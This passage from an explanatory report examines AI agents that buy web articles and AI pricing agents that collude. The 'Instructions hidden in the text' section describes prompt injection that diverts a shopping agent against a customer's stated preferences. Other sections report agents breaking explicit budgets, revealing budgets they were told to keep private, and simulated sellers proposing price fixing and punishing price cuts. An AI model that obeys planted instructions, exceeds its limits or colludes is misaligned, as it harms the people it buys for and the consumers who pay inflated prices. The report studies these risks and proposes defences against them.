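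Language-model sellers are surprisingly bad at exploiting a known ceiling. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, had five models bargain with copies of themselves over cheap groceries, 80 times in each condition. In each of up to six rounds, both sides named a price at the same moment. If the buyer's bid was at least as high as the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint. Sellers did worse when only they knew both sides' limits:

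| Model | Seller's share of the gain when both sides know both limits | Seller's share when only the seller knows both |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43% | 42% |

Buyers who didn't know the seller's limit often opened with a bid below it. Sellers who knew the buyer's limit asked for less and conceded more. Trying to mislead the buyer didn't help the sellers either. In one negotiation, a seller that would have taken $1.29 called $1.95, 51 percent more, a fair price.

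Revealing a ceiling is still unsafe despite these results. A content server can charge the ceiling with one line of code and no language model. The midpoint rule also kept sellers from making a final quote, which is what a 402 response is. And the weakness may not last, since Miceli-Barone and colleagues found that training a small Qwen model to maximize its own profit made it a stronger but less honest bargainer.

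### Paying before reading

An agent that is charged a fair price can still end up with a worthless page. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described the paradox that buyers can't judge the value of information until they have it, and then no longer need to pay for it. A customer can inspect a folding bike before buying it, but if the newspaper lets the agent read the tram story first, it has given the story away.

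A dishonest seller can therefore charge for an empty page, a copied one or one that a language model invented. Software can detect an empty page by counting words, but only after the assistant has paid. A copied page may answer the question well, but the cent goes to the copier instead of the newspaper. The invented page does the most harm, much more than the loss of a cent, because it may give a fluent but false reason for the council's vote, which the assistant then repeats to the person who asked.

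An agent can have good reason to keep buying even when most pages are bad, so sellers of junk can profit from it for a long time. If a real article is worth 5 cents and a share *g* of the articles on offer are real, an average purchase is worth 5*g* cents. If the agent can recognize and discard the bad pages afterward, buying at a price of one cent makes sense as long as *g* is above 20 percent.

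Honest sellers may not last as long. If half the pages are junk and an agent can't tell which, it will pay at most 2.5 cents, so a newspaper that needs 3 cents for an investigation can't sell it. When that newspaper leaves, the share of real articles falls and agents pay even less. The economist George Akerlof described the same decline in the market for used cars in 1970.

The closest evidence on quality comes from wholesale buying. *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models run online stores for a simulated year, five times each. The models bought stock from 576 suppliers, 152 of them fraudulent. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 0.12 percent of its spending to fraudulent suppliers, and Qwen3.5-Plus lost 20.11 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 18.48 percent but still made the largest profit, partly because many of the fraudulent suppliers delivered most of the goods.

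The models fell for the crudest scam, a demand for a membership fee, only three times in the whole test. Defective goods accounted for 53.4 percent of the money that went to fraudulent suppliers, and the buyer could discover the defects only after paying. Opus 4.7 did well mainly by walking away from fraudulent suppliers. It placed an order after 4.0 percent of its approaches to them, compared with 31.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

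The ranking of the models is uncertain. For 15 of the 18, the loss varied between runs by more than the model's average loss, and GLM 5.2 lost 2 percent in one configuration and 20 percent in another. The broader and more reliable pattern is that recent models refuse offers that look wrong but still buy goods with defects they can't see. Articles are probably harder to judge than stock, because a broken product is obvious on delivery, while an invented reason for a vote in an article isn't.

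### Choosing the wrong seller

An agent can also go wrong before it sees a price, by approaching the wrong seller or failing to compare several. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market in which Microsoft researchers studied this. Agents for up to 100 customers searched among up to 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors, and exchanged messages with the businesses' agents. Each customer's agent had to find everything the customer wanted at the lowest price.

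In tests with three businesses, every model strongly favored the first offer it received, accepting it between 60 and 100 percent of the time. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it every time in some tests. The most balanced result came from GPT-4.1 when it hired contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60 percent of the time and the third 13 percent.

The order of search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, regardless of its position in the list. But the small model Qwen3-4B picked the third business listed in 57 percent of restaurant searches and 67 percent of contractor searches.

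Accepting the first offer isn't naive when all the offers are equally good, because the customer loses nothing and saves time. Better evidence of harm comes from a test in which Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100. The customers' total gain fell by 4 percent with GPT-4o, 44 percent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, so a longer list mainly gave them more chances to pick a bad one. The models are about a year old, and newer ones may compare businesses more carefully.

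If an assistant asks several sites for the tram story at once, this habit rewards the fastest server, so a copier that answers immediately could beat the newspaper that wrote the story. The problem is smaller in Pay Per Crawl because the agent usually requests a particular page, so sellers aren't competing to answer first.

Li and colleagues tested how agents choose a paid service from a catalog. They built a search tool that returned up to ten results from a public list of x402 services, then had MiniMax-M2.7, GPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 choose among them. They ran 15 queries in each of 12 categories, such as weather and document generation. When the researchers added one service with a carefully written name and description, the models chose it about 70 percent of the time.

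One ordinary-looking duplicate under a different domain won 27.5 percent of choices, and five together won 60.2 percent, though a single well-written listing did better than all five. The five did best in document generation, at 93 percent, and worst in the crowded cryptocurrency category, at 13 to 20 percent. Five places on a full list of ten would win half the choices if buyers chose at random, so duplicates seem to work mostly by crowding out competitors.

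The models in this test chose a service but didn't pay for it, so the percentages measure influence rather than losses. A long catalog can also offer little real choice. In April 2026, the 13,760 services in a live registry came from only 420 domains, and one domain accounted for 77.5 percent of the entries. That domain's owner may be honest, but an agent could compare ten of its listings without considering a second seller.

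### Instructions hidden in the text

A language model processes its operator's instructions and the seller's text in the same way, so a seller can hide instructions for a buyer's agent in a product description, web page or license. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Hidden text in a license could, for example, steer the agent toward one seller or discourage it from comparing prices.

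*Whispers of Wealth* (Debi, Zhu and Gupta, 2026) tests whether instructions hidden in a product description can manipulate a shopping agent. The agent was built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and used Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which customers sign records of what they want, what is in the cart and what they agree to pay. It was asked for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials without hidden text, the agent never ranked an irrelevant product first. In ten trials with instructions hidden in one product's description, it ranked that product first every time, and in six of them the choice clearly contradicted the customer's stated preferences.

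In a separate test, a malicious user tried to obtain another customer's data and succeeded in two of ten trials. None of these attacks broke a signature, which proves what the customer approved but not that the agent had a good reason to recommend it.

Ten trials with one older model can't establish a general rate, since even ten successes are compatible with a true rate of about 70 percent. The customer still had to approve the cart. Bansal and colleagues compared more models and found large differences. Hidden instructions had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they often diverted every payment from GPT-4o and two small open models. The small models also fell for invented awards and customer reviews.

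A price in a fixed format makes this much harder. Ordinary code can read "USD 0.01" from a header, and the surrounding text can't change the number. The article itself has to go through a language model, so an operator should not give that model access to the wallet. Hidden text in the tram story could then distort the answer but couldn't authorize another payment. Debi and colleagues likewise recommend checks that run outside the model.

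### Breaking the budget

Agents sometimes ignore an explicit limit. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, nine models took turns as buyer and seller in negotiations over 50 products. The buyer's budget ranged from 20 percent below the wholesale price to 20 percent above the retail price, and each negotiation could last up to 30 rounds. A tenth model, GPT-4o, judged whether the two sides had reached a deal and at what price.

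| Buyer | Rate of deals above budget |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% |
| o3 | 2.73% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% |

All of these violations occurred when the budget was below the retail price. The lowest rates may partly reflect mistakes by GPT-4o, but a rate of 12 percent is hard to explain that way.

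Generous budgets led some buyers to pay more than the retail price, even though they knew what it was. Their instructions were not to reveal their budget unless necessary, but many did so as soon as the seller asked. The seller then raised its price toward that number, and the buyer accepted. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models avoided this mistake. Across all the models, though, buyers with large budgets settled sooner, and their average discount was up to 9 percentage points smaller than that of buyers with small budgets.

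These results suggest giving the model a lower target than the real limit. An operator willing to pay five cents for an article could tell the model to aim for one cent and enforce the five-cent limit in code. The model then can't reveal the real limit or exceed it.

The models in these experiments are now old, and newer tests suggest that the best models have improved a lot while cheap ones remain risky. In Liang and Xu's supply-chain negotiations, the strongest models never signed a loss-making contract. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested whether trading agents respect a limit on how much of an asset they may hold. In one of its three settings, GPT-5.4 broke the limit in 2 percent of the cases where it acted, while GPT-5.4-mini did so in 92 percent. Neither broke it in the other two settings, so the failure depends heavily on the task as well as the model.

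Trading isn't the same as buying articles, but the gap between the two models matters here because an operator is unlikely to pay for its best model to make one-cent purchases. The agents that handle these purchases may therefore be the least likely to stay within a limit.

An agent can also exceed its budget by repeating a purchase. *Token Budgets* (2026) documents 63 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which deployed agents overran their budgets, and it names loops that repeat a failed step as a common cause. Those cases concern the agents' running costs, but purchases can repeat in the same way. An agent that can't extract the text of the tram story might keep buying it, and Pay Per Crawl would charge for every successful fetch, so a thousand fetches would cost $10.

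### Giving away personal data

An agent can also reveal too much about its principal. *Hardening x402* (Stantchev, 2026) points out that an x402 payment message can include the page's address, a description and a reason for the purchase. The seller and the facilitator receive this information before any money moves, and they usually have no agreement with the operator about how to handle personal data.

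The address of the tram story reveals little about the reader, but that of an article about a rare disease may reveal a lot. A careless agent could also write the reader's name or email address in the reason field, and a dishonest seller could ask for such details as if the payment required them. The newspaper has to know which page it is selling, but the facilitator doesn't need that information to transfer a cent. If the facilitator keeps the page addresses, it can link months of reading to one wallet.

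Stantchev built a filter that removes personal details from these messages and tested it on 2,000 synthetic examples. It found every email address, card number and social security number, but only 55 percent of names. A name like "john-smith" is hard to recognize in a web address because there is no sentence around it. Stantchev chose how many examples would contain personal data, so the test doesn't measure how common such leaks are in practice.

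The filter takes less than 6 milliseconds in 99 percent of cases, but an operator can protect the reason field more reliably by always sending the same neutral text. This doesn't hide a name in the page's address. Removing that name could make the payment fail if the seller's software compares the address with the page requested, as one of Coinbase's libraries does.

### Safeguards for a one-cent purchase

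Spending caps are the simplest protection. Stantchev's software can limit how much an agent spends per payment, per seller and per day. With limits of five cents per article and $1 a day, a seller that charges the full five cents can take at most $1 a day, over 20 purchases. Caps limit the losses from overpricing, loops and hidden instructions, but they don't stop an agent from buying bad articles.

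A profit check rejects a purchase that costs more than it is worth to the principal, even if the budget allows it. That value is hard to estimate. If the operator earns 2 cents from an average answer, code can reject any article priced above 2 cents at no cost. This rule will wrongly reject a few valuable articles, but having a language model judge each one could easily cost more than the article.

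Comparing prices helps against inflated quotes and the habit of taking the first offer. Suppose equally good articles cost 1 or 2 cents with equal probability. A single quote averages 1.5 cents and the cheaper of two averages 1.25, so the second quote saves a quarter of a cent. A third saves only another eighth of a cent. If ordinary code reads the prices at negligible cost, even the third quote is worth requesting. If each quote takes a language-model call that costs half a cent, the agent should accept the first reasonable price.

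Samples let a buyer check quality, but they work better for some content than others. Twenty rows from a large data feed show its quality while revealing little of the data, especially if the buyer picks the rows. The first paragraph of the tram story probably gives the reason for the vote, so a free sample could replace the sale. A dishonest seller could also write one good paragraph and nothing else. Having a model read a 500-token sample at $3 per million tokens costs the buyer 0.15 cents, or 15 percent of the price.

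Reputation is probably the best protection against bad pages, because an operator can spread the cost of checking over many purchases. Suppose it buys 1,000 articles a day for a total of $10 and carefully checks ten of them at 3 cents each. The checks cost 30 cents, or 3 percent of what it spends on articles. If a seller sends junk half the time, checking five of its pages gives a 97 percent chance of finding at least one bad one.

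The operator should keep these results in a database that its code consults before each purchase. Relying on the model's own notes is riskier. In tests by Fan and colleagues, agents could save notes about their suppliers, yet 16 of the 18 models showed no clear sign of getting better prices on repeat orders. A dishonest seller can also return under a new domain. Buying only from established newspapers avoids this problem at no extra cost, but it shuts out honest newcomers.

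Escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer confirms delivery, makes little sense for a single one-cent article. Each blockchain transfer costs a tenth to a quarter of a cent, so paying into escrow and out again would use up 20 to 50 percent of the price. The agent could also read the article, reject it and keep a copy. For a $20 monthly license, the same transfer fees would be negligible and a dispute might be worth settling.

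Human approval is too expensive for routine purchases. Five seconds of attention from someone whose time is worth $20 an hour costs 2.8 cents, almost three times the price of the article. Bansal and colleagues favor keeping people involved mainly when the stakes are high, which here could mean setting the daily budget or signing a monthly license. A person might have caught the six shoe recommendations that contradicted the customer's preferences. But a person approving the purchase of the tram story wouldn't have read it either, so approval does little to protect against a bad article.

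## Collusion among sellers, buyers and intermediaries

Comparing prices protects an agent only if the sellers compete. If three newspapers all charge five cents for the tram story, asking each for a quote saves nothing. Sellers collude when they hold prices above the competitive level, and buyers can collude to hold prices below it. None of the evidence concerns web content, and nearly all of it comes from simulations in which software posts prices for invented products, without haggling.

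### Four ways to hold a price

In an explicit agreement, the newspapers or their pricing agents tell one another to charge five cents. Software can do this without being told to. A forum post, *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, describes simulated sellers that had a chat channel and whose only goal was to maximize profit. One proposed that everyone ask for 63 in the next round and that nobody undercut.

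Sellers can collude tacitly, without exchanging messages. For example, each newspaper might keep its price at five cents because it expects the others to match any cut. A shared intermediary can produce the same result if the newspapers all let it set their prices, even if they never contact one another. In open collective licensing, publishers announce that a single organization will negotiate for all of them.

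US antitrust law, chiefly the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. It therefore covers an explicit agreement among newspapers to charge five cents for access, but generally not tacit collusion, in which they make no agreement. The legality of shared pricing software and collective licenses depends on how they work.

### When a high price lasts

Suppose two publishers sell interchangeable articles that cost nothing to deliver, and a day's supply is worth $10 to the only buyer. If both publishers charge $10, they split the sales and earn $5 each per day. A publisher that undercuts slightly takes every sale and earns nearly $10 that day. Its rival then cuts its price too, and competition drives the price to zero, so neither earns anything again.

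Let *δ* be the value today of a dollar earned tomorrow. Keeping the high price is worth

5 + 5*δ* + 5*δ*² + … = 5 / (1 − *δ*),

and undercutting is worth about 10. Collusion holds if 5 / (1 − *δ*) is at least 10, which means that *δ* must be at least 0.5. With *n* publishers, each earns only 10/*n* per day from the high price, so the condition becomes

*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

For ten publishers the threshold is 0.9.

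Real publishers easily pass this test. At 5 percent annual interest, a dollar received tomorrow is worth $0.99987 today, so by this formula about 7,500 publishers could hold the price. But the formula assumes that the buyer never leaves and that everyone notices a price cut by the next day. If there is a 1 percent chance each day that the buyer leaves for good, *δ* falls to 0.99 and the limit is 100 publishers. If a secret discount also goes unnoticed for 30 days, the publisher that offers it collects nearly $10 on each of those days. Collusion then requires *δ*³⁰, or 0.74, to be at least 1 − 1/*n*, so at most three publishers can sustain it.

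A large buyer can make undercutting a collusive price more tempting by placing bigger orders. If it buys a year's articles under one contract, the publisher that undercuts wins a year's revenue before anyone can respond. At 5 percent interest and with no risk of the buyer leaving, the largest number of publishers that can sustain collusion drops from about 7,500 to 21.

These thresholds show when collusion is possible, but they don't predict whether it will happen, because the same patient publishers could also compete every day. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about the theory in general. Finding out which outcome a particular pricing program reaches requires an experiment.

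### Pricing agents in simulated markets

The modern experiments began with Q-learning, an older method in which software learns the value of each action by trial and error. Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that Q-learning sellers learn to charge high prices and punish price cuts without communicating, though only after long and costly training.

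In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices in Calvano's market, where the products differ slightly and a price cut attracts only some of the rival's customers. Each unit costs 1 to make. The competitive price, at which neither seller could gain by changing its price alone, is 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92. Before each of 300 rounds, each agent saw both sellers' recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion.

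In tests with GPT-4, prices ended above the competitive level under both prompts, each of which was run 21 times. The average price was 1.69 when the prompt pointed out that lower prices usually sell more. Prices were higher, and profits were close to the monopoly level, when the prompt just repeated the profit goal. A newspaper could therefore raise its own prices and its competitors' by including a legally unobjectionable sentence in its agent's prompt.

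The latest version of the study adds 21 runs done with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72, so a few runs with high prices pulled the average up. Profits were 43 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Fish and colleagues also tested why GPT-4 kept prices high. They returned to early rounds of finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it set its price again. Prices rose by an average of 0.039. The effect is small, but it shows that a stated concern about price wars in the notes raised prices.

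The tram story is closer to the market that Bichler and colleagues studied, in which the products are identical and the cheapest seller gets every sale. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price every round kept prices high, even though such a market should make collusion harder. Buyers got only 15 percent of the gains from trade. In a second setup, each agent saw a summary of its own results but not the rival's price, and chose a new pricing plan only every 25 or 50 rounds. Buyers then got 95 percent of the gains.

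The second setup is also much cheaper to run, which matters for low-value goods, as Bichler and colleagues note. A newspaper selling one-cent articles may favor the more competitive design on cost alone.

### Whether high prices are collusion

High prices in these experiments don't prove that the agents have learned to collude. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, argue that collusion requires enforcement, meaning that rivals respond to a price cut in a way that makes the seller lose by it. To test for this, they copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price for one round (by 10 percent, for example), and compared the rival's next price in the two versions. A rival that only maximizes its current profit would lower its price by 29 to 44 percent of the cut, so a larger reduction suggests punishment.

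Of nine models that Tran and Yu prompted to set prices, only one punished competitors for undercutting it. Some of the others misjudged the market. Qwen3-8B, for instance, set prices far above the monopoly level, but dropped to about that level when the researchers multiplied every amount of money by ten, which should have made no difference. A seller like this overcharges by mistake, and an honest competitor can undercut it without being punished.

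The exception was GPT-5.2 in Fish and colleagues' setup. It matched the whole price cut, though only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices. This result is more worrying than the average suggests because GPT-5.2 was among the most capable models tested, but eight sessions are too few to show that punishment becomes common as models improve.

### What weakens or sustains high prices

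*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested how differences between sellers affect collusion. The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1, an open model. The study varied their patience by telling them to maximize profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
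| Two agents with unequal access to rivals' past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps adapting | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the theory predicts, but a difference in model size didn't, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. The rise with three sellers is surprising, though part of it may come from the benchmark, since the competitive price normally falls when a seller joins the market.

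A fifth seller nearly eliminated the markup in this study, but the threshold for collusion depends heavily on the model. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Jun Yeong Lee (2026) ran markets of four sellers with cheap models from four companies, 20 times for each combination. Markets with only Claude agents captured 79 percent of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, compared with 72 percent for Gemini and 24 percent for DeepSeek. GPT agents captured none because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove customers away.

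Mixing models didn't reliably lower prices in Lee's experiments. Only the market with one seller from each company was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Gemini usually set the high price, but the other sellers priced a few cents below it and DeepSeek earned the most. A newspaper whose agent leads prices upward may therefore increase its rivals' profits more than its own.

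Researchers disagree about what happens when sellers see one another's prices. In one test by Bichler and colleagues, hiding the rival's price roughly halved the markup. By contrast, *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) proves that in its model, sellers that track rivals' prices reach the competitive outcome, and that each seller does best by tracking them.

The two results are compatible because the sellers use the information differently. Wu and Zeevi's sellers use rivals' prices to estimate demand and then maximize the expected revenue from their next sale. A language model can also use rivals' prices to predict retaliation, which gives it a reason not to cut its own price. Hiding prices isn't a sure remedy. In a single run by Bichler and colleagues, a seller that couldn't see its rival's price learned from its own sales that high prices worked, and the market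 price stayed at about twice the competitive level.

The best evidence from a real market comes from German gas stations. Lee recounts, as do Keppo and colleagues, a study by Assad and colleagues which found that profit margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. The software predates language models, and the study can't show how the programs reached higher prices, but its findings make the simulations harder to dismiss.

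### Proposed remedies

Telling agents not to collude is the easiest remedy, but it is unreliable. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and tested three interventions. A warning in the prompt lowered prices but left some above the competitive level. Deducting expected legal damages from a seller's profit brought prices close to the competitive level under the profit-focused prompt. Adding an active third seller had the strongest effect, pushing prices below the competitive level.

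Garra's agents were less collusive than GPT-4 to begin with. Under the profit-focused prompt, 76 percent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 percent ended above the monopoly price. The remedies might therefore be less effective on agents more prone to collude. Lee describes a similar result from a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which outside enforcement reduced collusion but a ban in the prompt did not. But Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini did respond to an instruction to avoid collusion.

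*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) proposes certifying agents before they make market decisions. Certifying only the model wouldn't be enough, because Bichler and colleagues got both nearly competitive and nearly monopoly prices by changing what the agents saw and how often they chose. A regulator would have to test the newspaper's whole pricing system, preferably against several kinds of competitor.

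### Platforms and sellers that exploit the same buyer

A platform and its sellers can together harm buyers without coordinating. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a platform that ranks products, six sellers that write the descriptions, and an agent that buys for consumers. In each of 100 runs, the platform and the sellers learned by trial and error over 20,000 rounds.

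The measure of harm is consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price:

| Who learns to exploit the agent | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| Only the platform | −27.0% |
| Only the sellers | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

The separate effects add up to a loss of 17.4 percent, less than half the actual loss. The platform learned to rank products by what sellers paid, which put worse products in the top positions that the agent favored. The descriptions then persuaded the agent to buy those products. When the platform ranked by quality, better sellers could afford more persuasive descriptions, which mostly helped good products.

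The buying agent in this simulation was a formula, not a language model. Based on tests of models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, Affonso gave list position 8 to 10 times as much influence as differences in quality and price. But list position hardly affected GPT-4.1's choices in Bansal and colleagues' tests. The 37 percent loss therefore depends on a bias that may not exist in every model or task. When the simulated agent lacked this bias, the extra harm from joint learning almost disappeared.

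The mechanism would matter for the tram story if the assistant found newspapers through a search service that sold its top positions. A copier could buy first place and write a description that appeals to the agent. Competition law would hardly apply, because the service and the copier have agreed only to an ordinary advertisement. An operator can protect itself by shuffling the results before its model reads them.

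### Buyers that hold prices down

AI companies could also coordinate against publishers. Suppose a newspaper asks two of them for $5 a day each, and its articles are worth $10 a day to either. If only one refuses, the newspaper still earns $5 a day and can hold out for its price. If both refuse, it earns nothing from AI and may soon accept $1 a day from each. Each company gives up a gain of $5 a day during the boycott and saves $4 a day afterward, so it recovers the loss from a ten-day boycott in 12.5 days.

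Each company is also tempted to break the boycott, because its assistant would then be the only one that could use the articles. That advantage is largest for exclusive news and smallest for facts available elsewhere. Because there are only a few large buyers, each could quickly notice if another had signed a contract.

The closest experimental evidence comes from auctions. Fish and colleagues had pairs of language-model agents bid repeatedly for an item that both valued equally. Competition should have pushed their bids up to that value, but the agents kept them lower, much as the pricing agents had kept prices high. The comparison with news is loose, because assistants don't have to outbid one another for an article.

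Similar behavior by AI companies doesn't prove an agreement. The head of Denmark's joint publishing organization told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google, the maker of Gemini, don't dispute having trained on Danish news but won't pay for it. Each company has its own reason to refuse, since it already has the text. Showing collusion would require further evidence, such as messages about what to offer or refusals that make sense only if the other company refuses too.

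US law treats an agreement among buyers to push prices down much like an agreement among sellers to push them up. European authorities are more open to some joint buying. According to Steptoe's *Hot issues at the intersection of AI, antitrust and intellectual property*, the European Commission sees benefits in groups that jointly negotiate technology licenses, as well as risks from the information their members share. That policy concerns technology, so AI companies can't assume it covers news.

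### One network that prices many sites

A network such as Cloudflare could make collusion much easier, because it handles payments for thousands of competing sites. But under Pay Per Crawl, each owner chooses its own price and Cloudflare only collects the payment. Two newspapers that both charge one cent for a story may have copied each other or just picked a round number.

Suppose Cloudflare instead offered to set the best price for every site and kept 10 percent of the revenue. In the example with the $10 buyer, one publisher gains nearly $5 by undercutting the other, but Cloudflare gains nothing because the other publisher loses just as much. Cloudflare earns $1 a day if both charge $10 and almost nothing if they compete. Software that maximizes Cloudflare's income will therefore keep both prices at $10, even if the publishers are impatient and face no threat of punishment for undercutting.

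A pricing agent that learns from one publisher's own sales, as Archer and colleagues' LM Tree does, is much less dangerous than one that the network trains on sales from competing newspapers or sets to maximize their combined revenue. Fisher (2025), a lawyer at the American Antitrust Institute, reports that defenders of pricing software argue that better forecasts may also tempt cartel members to cheat when demand is high, but this offers little reassurance when a single program sets everyone's price.

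The leading US case concerns apartment rents. The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave its software confidential data and received rent recommendations based on one another's information. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement that would bar RealPage from using competitors' confidential data to calculate a rent and require any such data used to train its models to be at least 12 months old. Keppo and colleagues found that their agents colluded less when one had less information, and they see this as support for the theory behind the case.

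Using the same software as a competitor isn't illegal by itself. In August 2025, a federal appeals court in *Gibson v. Cendyn* rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The hotels were free to ignore the software's recommendations, and the guests who sued didn't claim that it shared one hotel's confidential data with another.

California has since gone further with AB 325, which took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers pricing tools that two or more parties use and that rely on competitor data. The law prohibits using or distributing such a tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing anyone to adopt the tool's recommended price.

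Under these rules, Cloudflare can probably collect prices that newspapers choose independently, and could probably suggest a price based on a newspaper's own sales. Basing the suggestion on rivals' confidential sales data would be much riskier, and so would making a recommended price a condition of service. The risk of a default price is somewhere in between. No newspaper has to accept it, but many small sites never change their defaults, so thousands might charge the same price.

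Newspapers can also depend on the same model without sharing a vendor. Lee's results suggest that two newspapers that independently run their pricing agents on Claude might reach high prices together without any agreement. The hotels' victory suggests that buying the same product separately would not count as an agreement in the US.

### The RSL Collective

The RSL Collective is a nonprofit that openly seeks to sell its members' content as a group. Publishers can use the RSL format without joining. The Reuters Institute reports that the collective has about 1,500 media members, including the *Guardian*, the Associated Press and Reddit. The collective plans to offer AI companies one license for all of its members' content at a single price. The members are still reviewing the plan, so no such license is in force. Digiday reports that a steering committee of publishers is drafting it.

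In *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*, Veseling (2026) reports that members of the RSL Collective pay no dues, can leave from month to month and can still make their own deals. The Collective hopes to collect a percentage of AI companies' product revenue and keep part of it to cover its costs, as the American music-licensing organization ASCAP does. Its head of partnerships, John Boyden, says that an AI company could sign one agreement instead of 100,000.

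Competitors that agree on a price look like a cartel, and the RSL Collective promises "bargaining power" and "fair market prices" on its website. Whether joint pricing makes content more expensive depends on how buyers use the content. If two newspapers offer interchangeable stories about trams, competition pushes the price toward zero and a joint license raises it. If an assistant needs both newspapers' archives to be useful, a joint license can lower the price.

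Suppose two newspapers sell complementary archives, and the number of AI companies that buy both is 12 minus the total price in dollars. If each newspaper sets its own price, both charge $4, because neither considers how its price reduces the other's sales. The total is $8, four companies buy, and the newspapers together earn $32. A joint seller would charge $6 for both archives, sell to six companies and earn $36, so both the newspapers and the buyers would be better off. A large library of news probably contains many archives that complement each other and many stories that compete.

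The Supreme Court used a related argument in *Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) when it held that a blanket music license wasn't automatically illegal price-fixing, because access to the whole catalog was a different product from permission to play one song. Courts must instead weigh such a license's benefits against its harm to competition. The license was easier to defend because composers could still license their songs individually.

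RSL Collective members' freedom to leave and to make separate deals matters legally, but it has to exist in practice. If members privately agreed to refuse individual offers, the license would look more like a boycott. Publishers on the steering committee would also take a risk if they told each other the prices in their existing AI contracts.

The comparison with ASCAP is incomplete because the RSL Collective isn't under a similar court order. ASCAP's order lets a federal judge set a reasonable fee when the two sides can't agree. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *How Really Simple Licensing May Change Online Content Licensing* (2025), lists antitrust among the Collective's possible legal problems.

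Other collective licenses are already available. The News/Media Alliance's *AI Licensing 101* (2025) describes the Alliance's optional license with the AI company ProRata and a Copyright Clearance Center license for AI training. In *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026), the Copyright Clearance Center argues that negotiating each use with every rightsholder would often be almost impossible. Agents make negotiation easier, which weakens this argument a little, but someone would still have to check who owns each work and how each company used it.

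### The argument that buyers are larger

Publishers answer the objection that they are forming a cartel by arguing that the AI companies buying their content are far more powerful. David Buttle, who works on the publisher coalition SPUR, told the Reuters Institute that the other side of the market is "a handful of players with endless resources". An AI company can do without one local newspaper but would find 1,500 publishers harder to replace. The Authors Guild makes a similar argument for freelance writers and complains that antitrust law has kept them from bargaining collectively.

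The imbalance is real, but US law has no general exception for small sellers that face a large buyer, so Congress would have to create one. A 2023 bill would have protected musicians who negotiated jointly with companies that develop or deploy generative AI, but AGORA lists it as defunct (*Protect Working Musicians Act of 2023*, 2023). The argument also fits some members of the RSL Collective better than others, since Reddit and Yahoo are not small. An exception limited to small publishers would be easier to justify than one for the whole industry.

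Joint bargaining has had mixed results in Denmark. The country's collective organization, founded in 2021, represents almost the entire Danish news industry. According to the Reuters Institute, it has reached interim agreements with Google, Bing and three other search engines over the snippets in their results, though it still disagrees with Google about the final price. It has no agreement with most large generative-AI companies and has sued OpenAI. Its members have stayed united, but no Danish news organization has a contract with OpenAI like those signed by some publishers elsewhere in Europe.

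### How well content markets fit

The conditions that help sellers collude are only partly present in content markets:

| Condition | Single articles | Large licenses |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers can see rivals' prices | Mostly, if they post them | No, contracts are usually private |
| Sales are small and frequent | Yes | No |
| There are few sellers | Sometimes, for local news | No, except for the largest archives |
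| Newcomers find it hard to enter | No, others can report the same facts | Yes, a large archive takes years to build |
| Buyers lack good alternatives | Rarely | Sometimes |
| No single buyer is very important | No | No |

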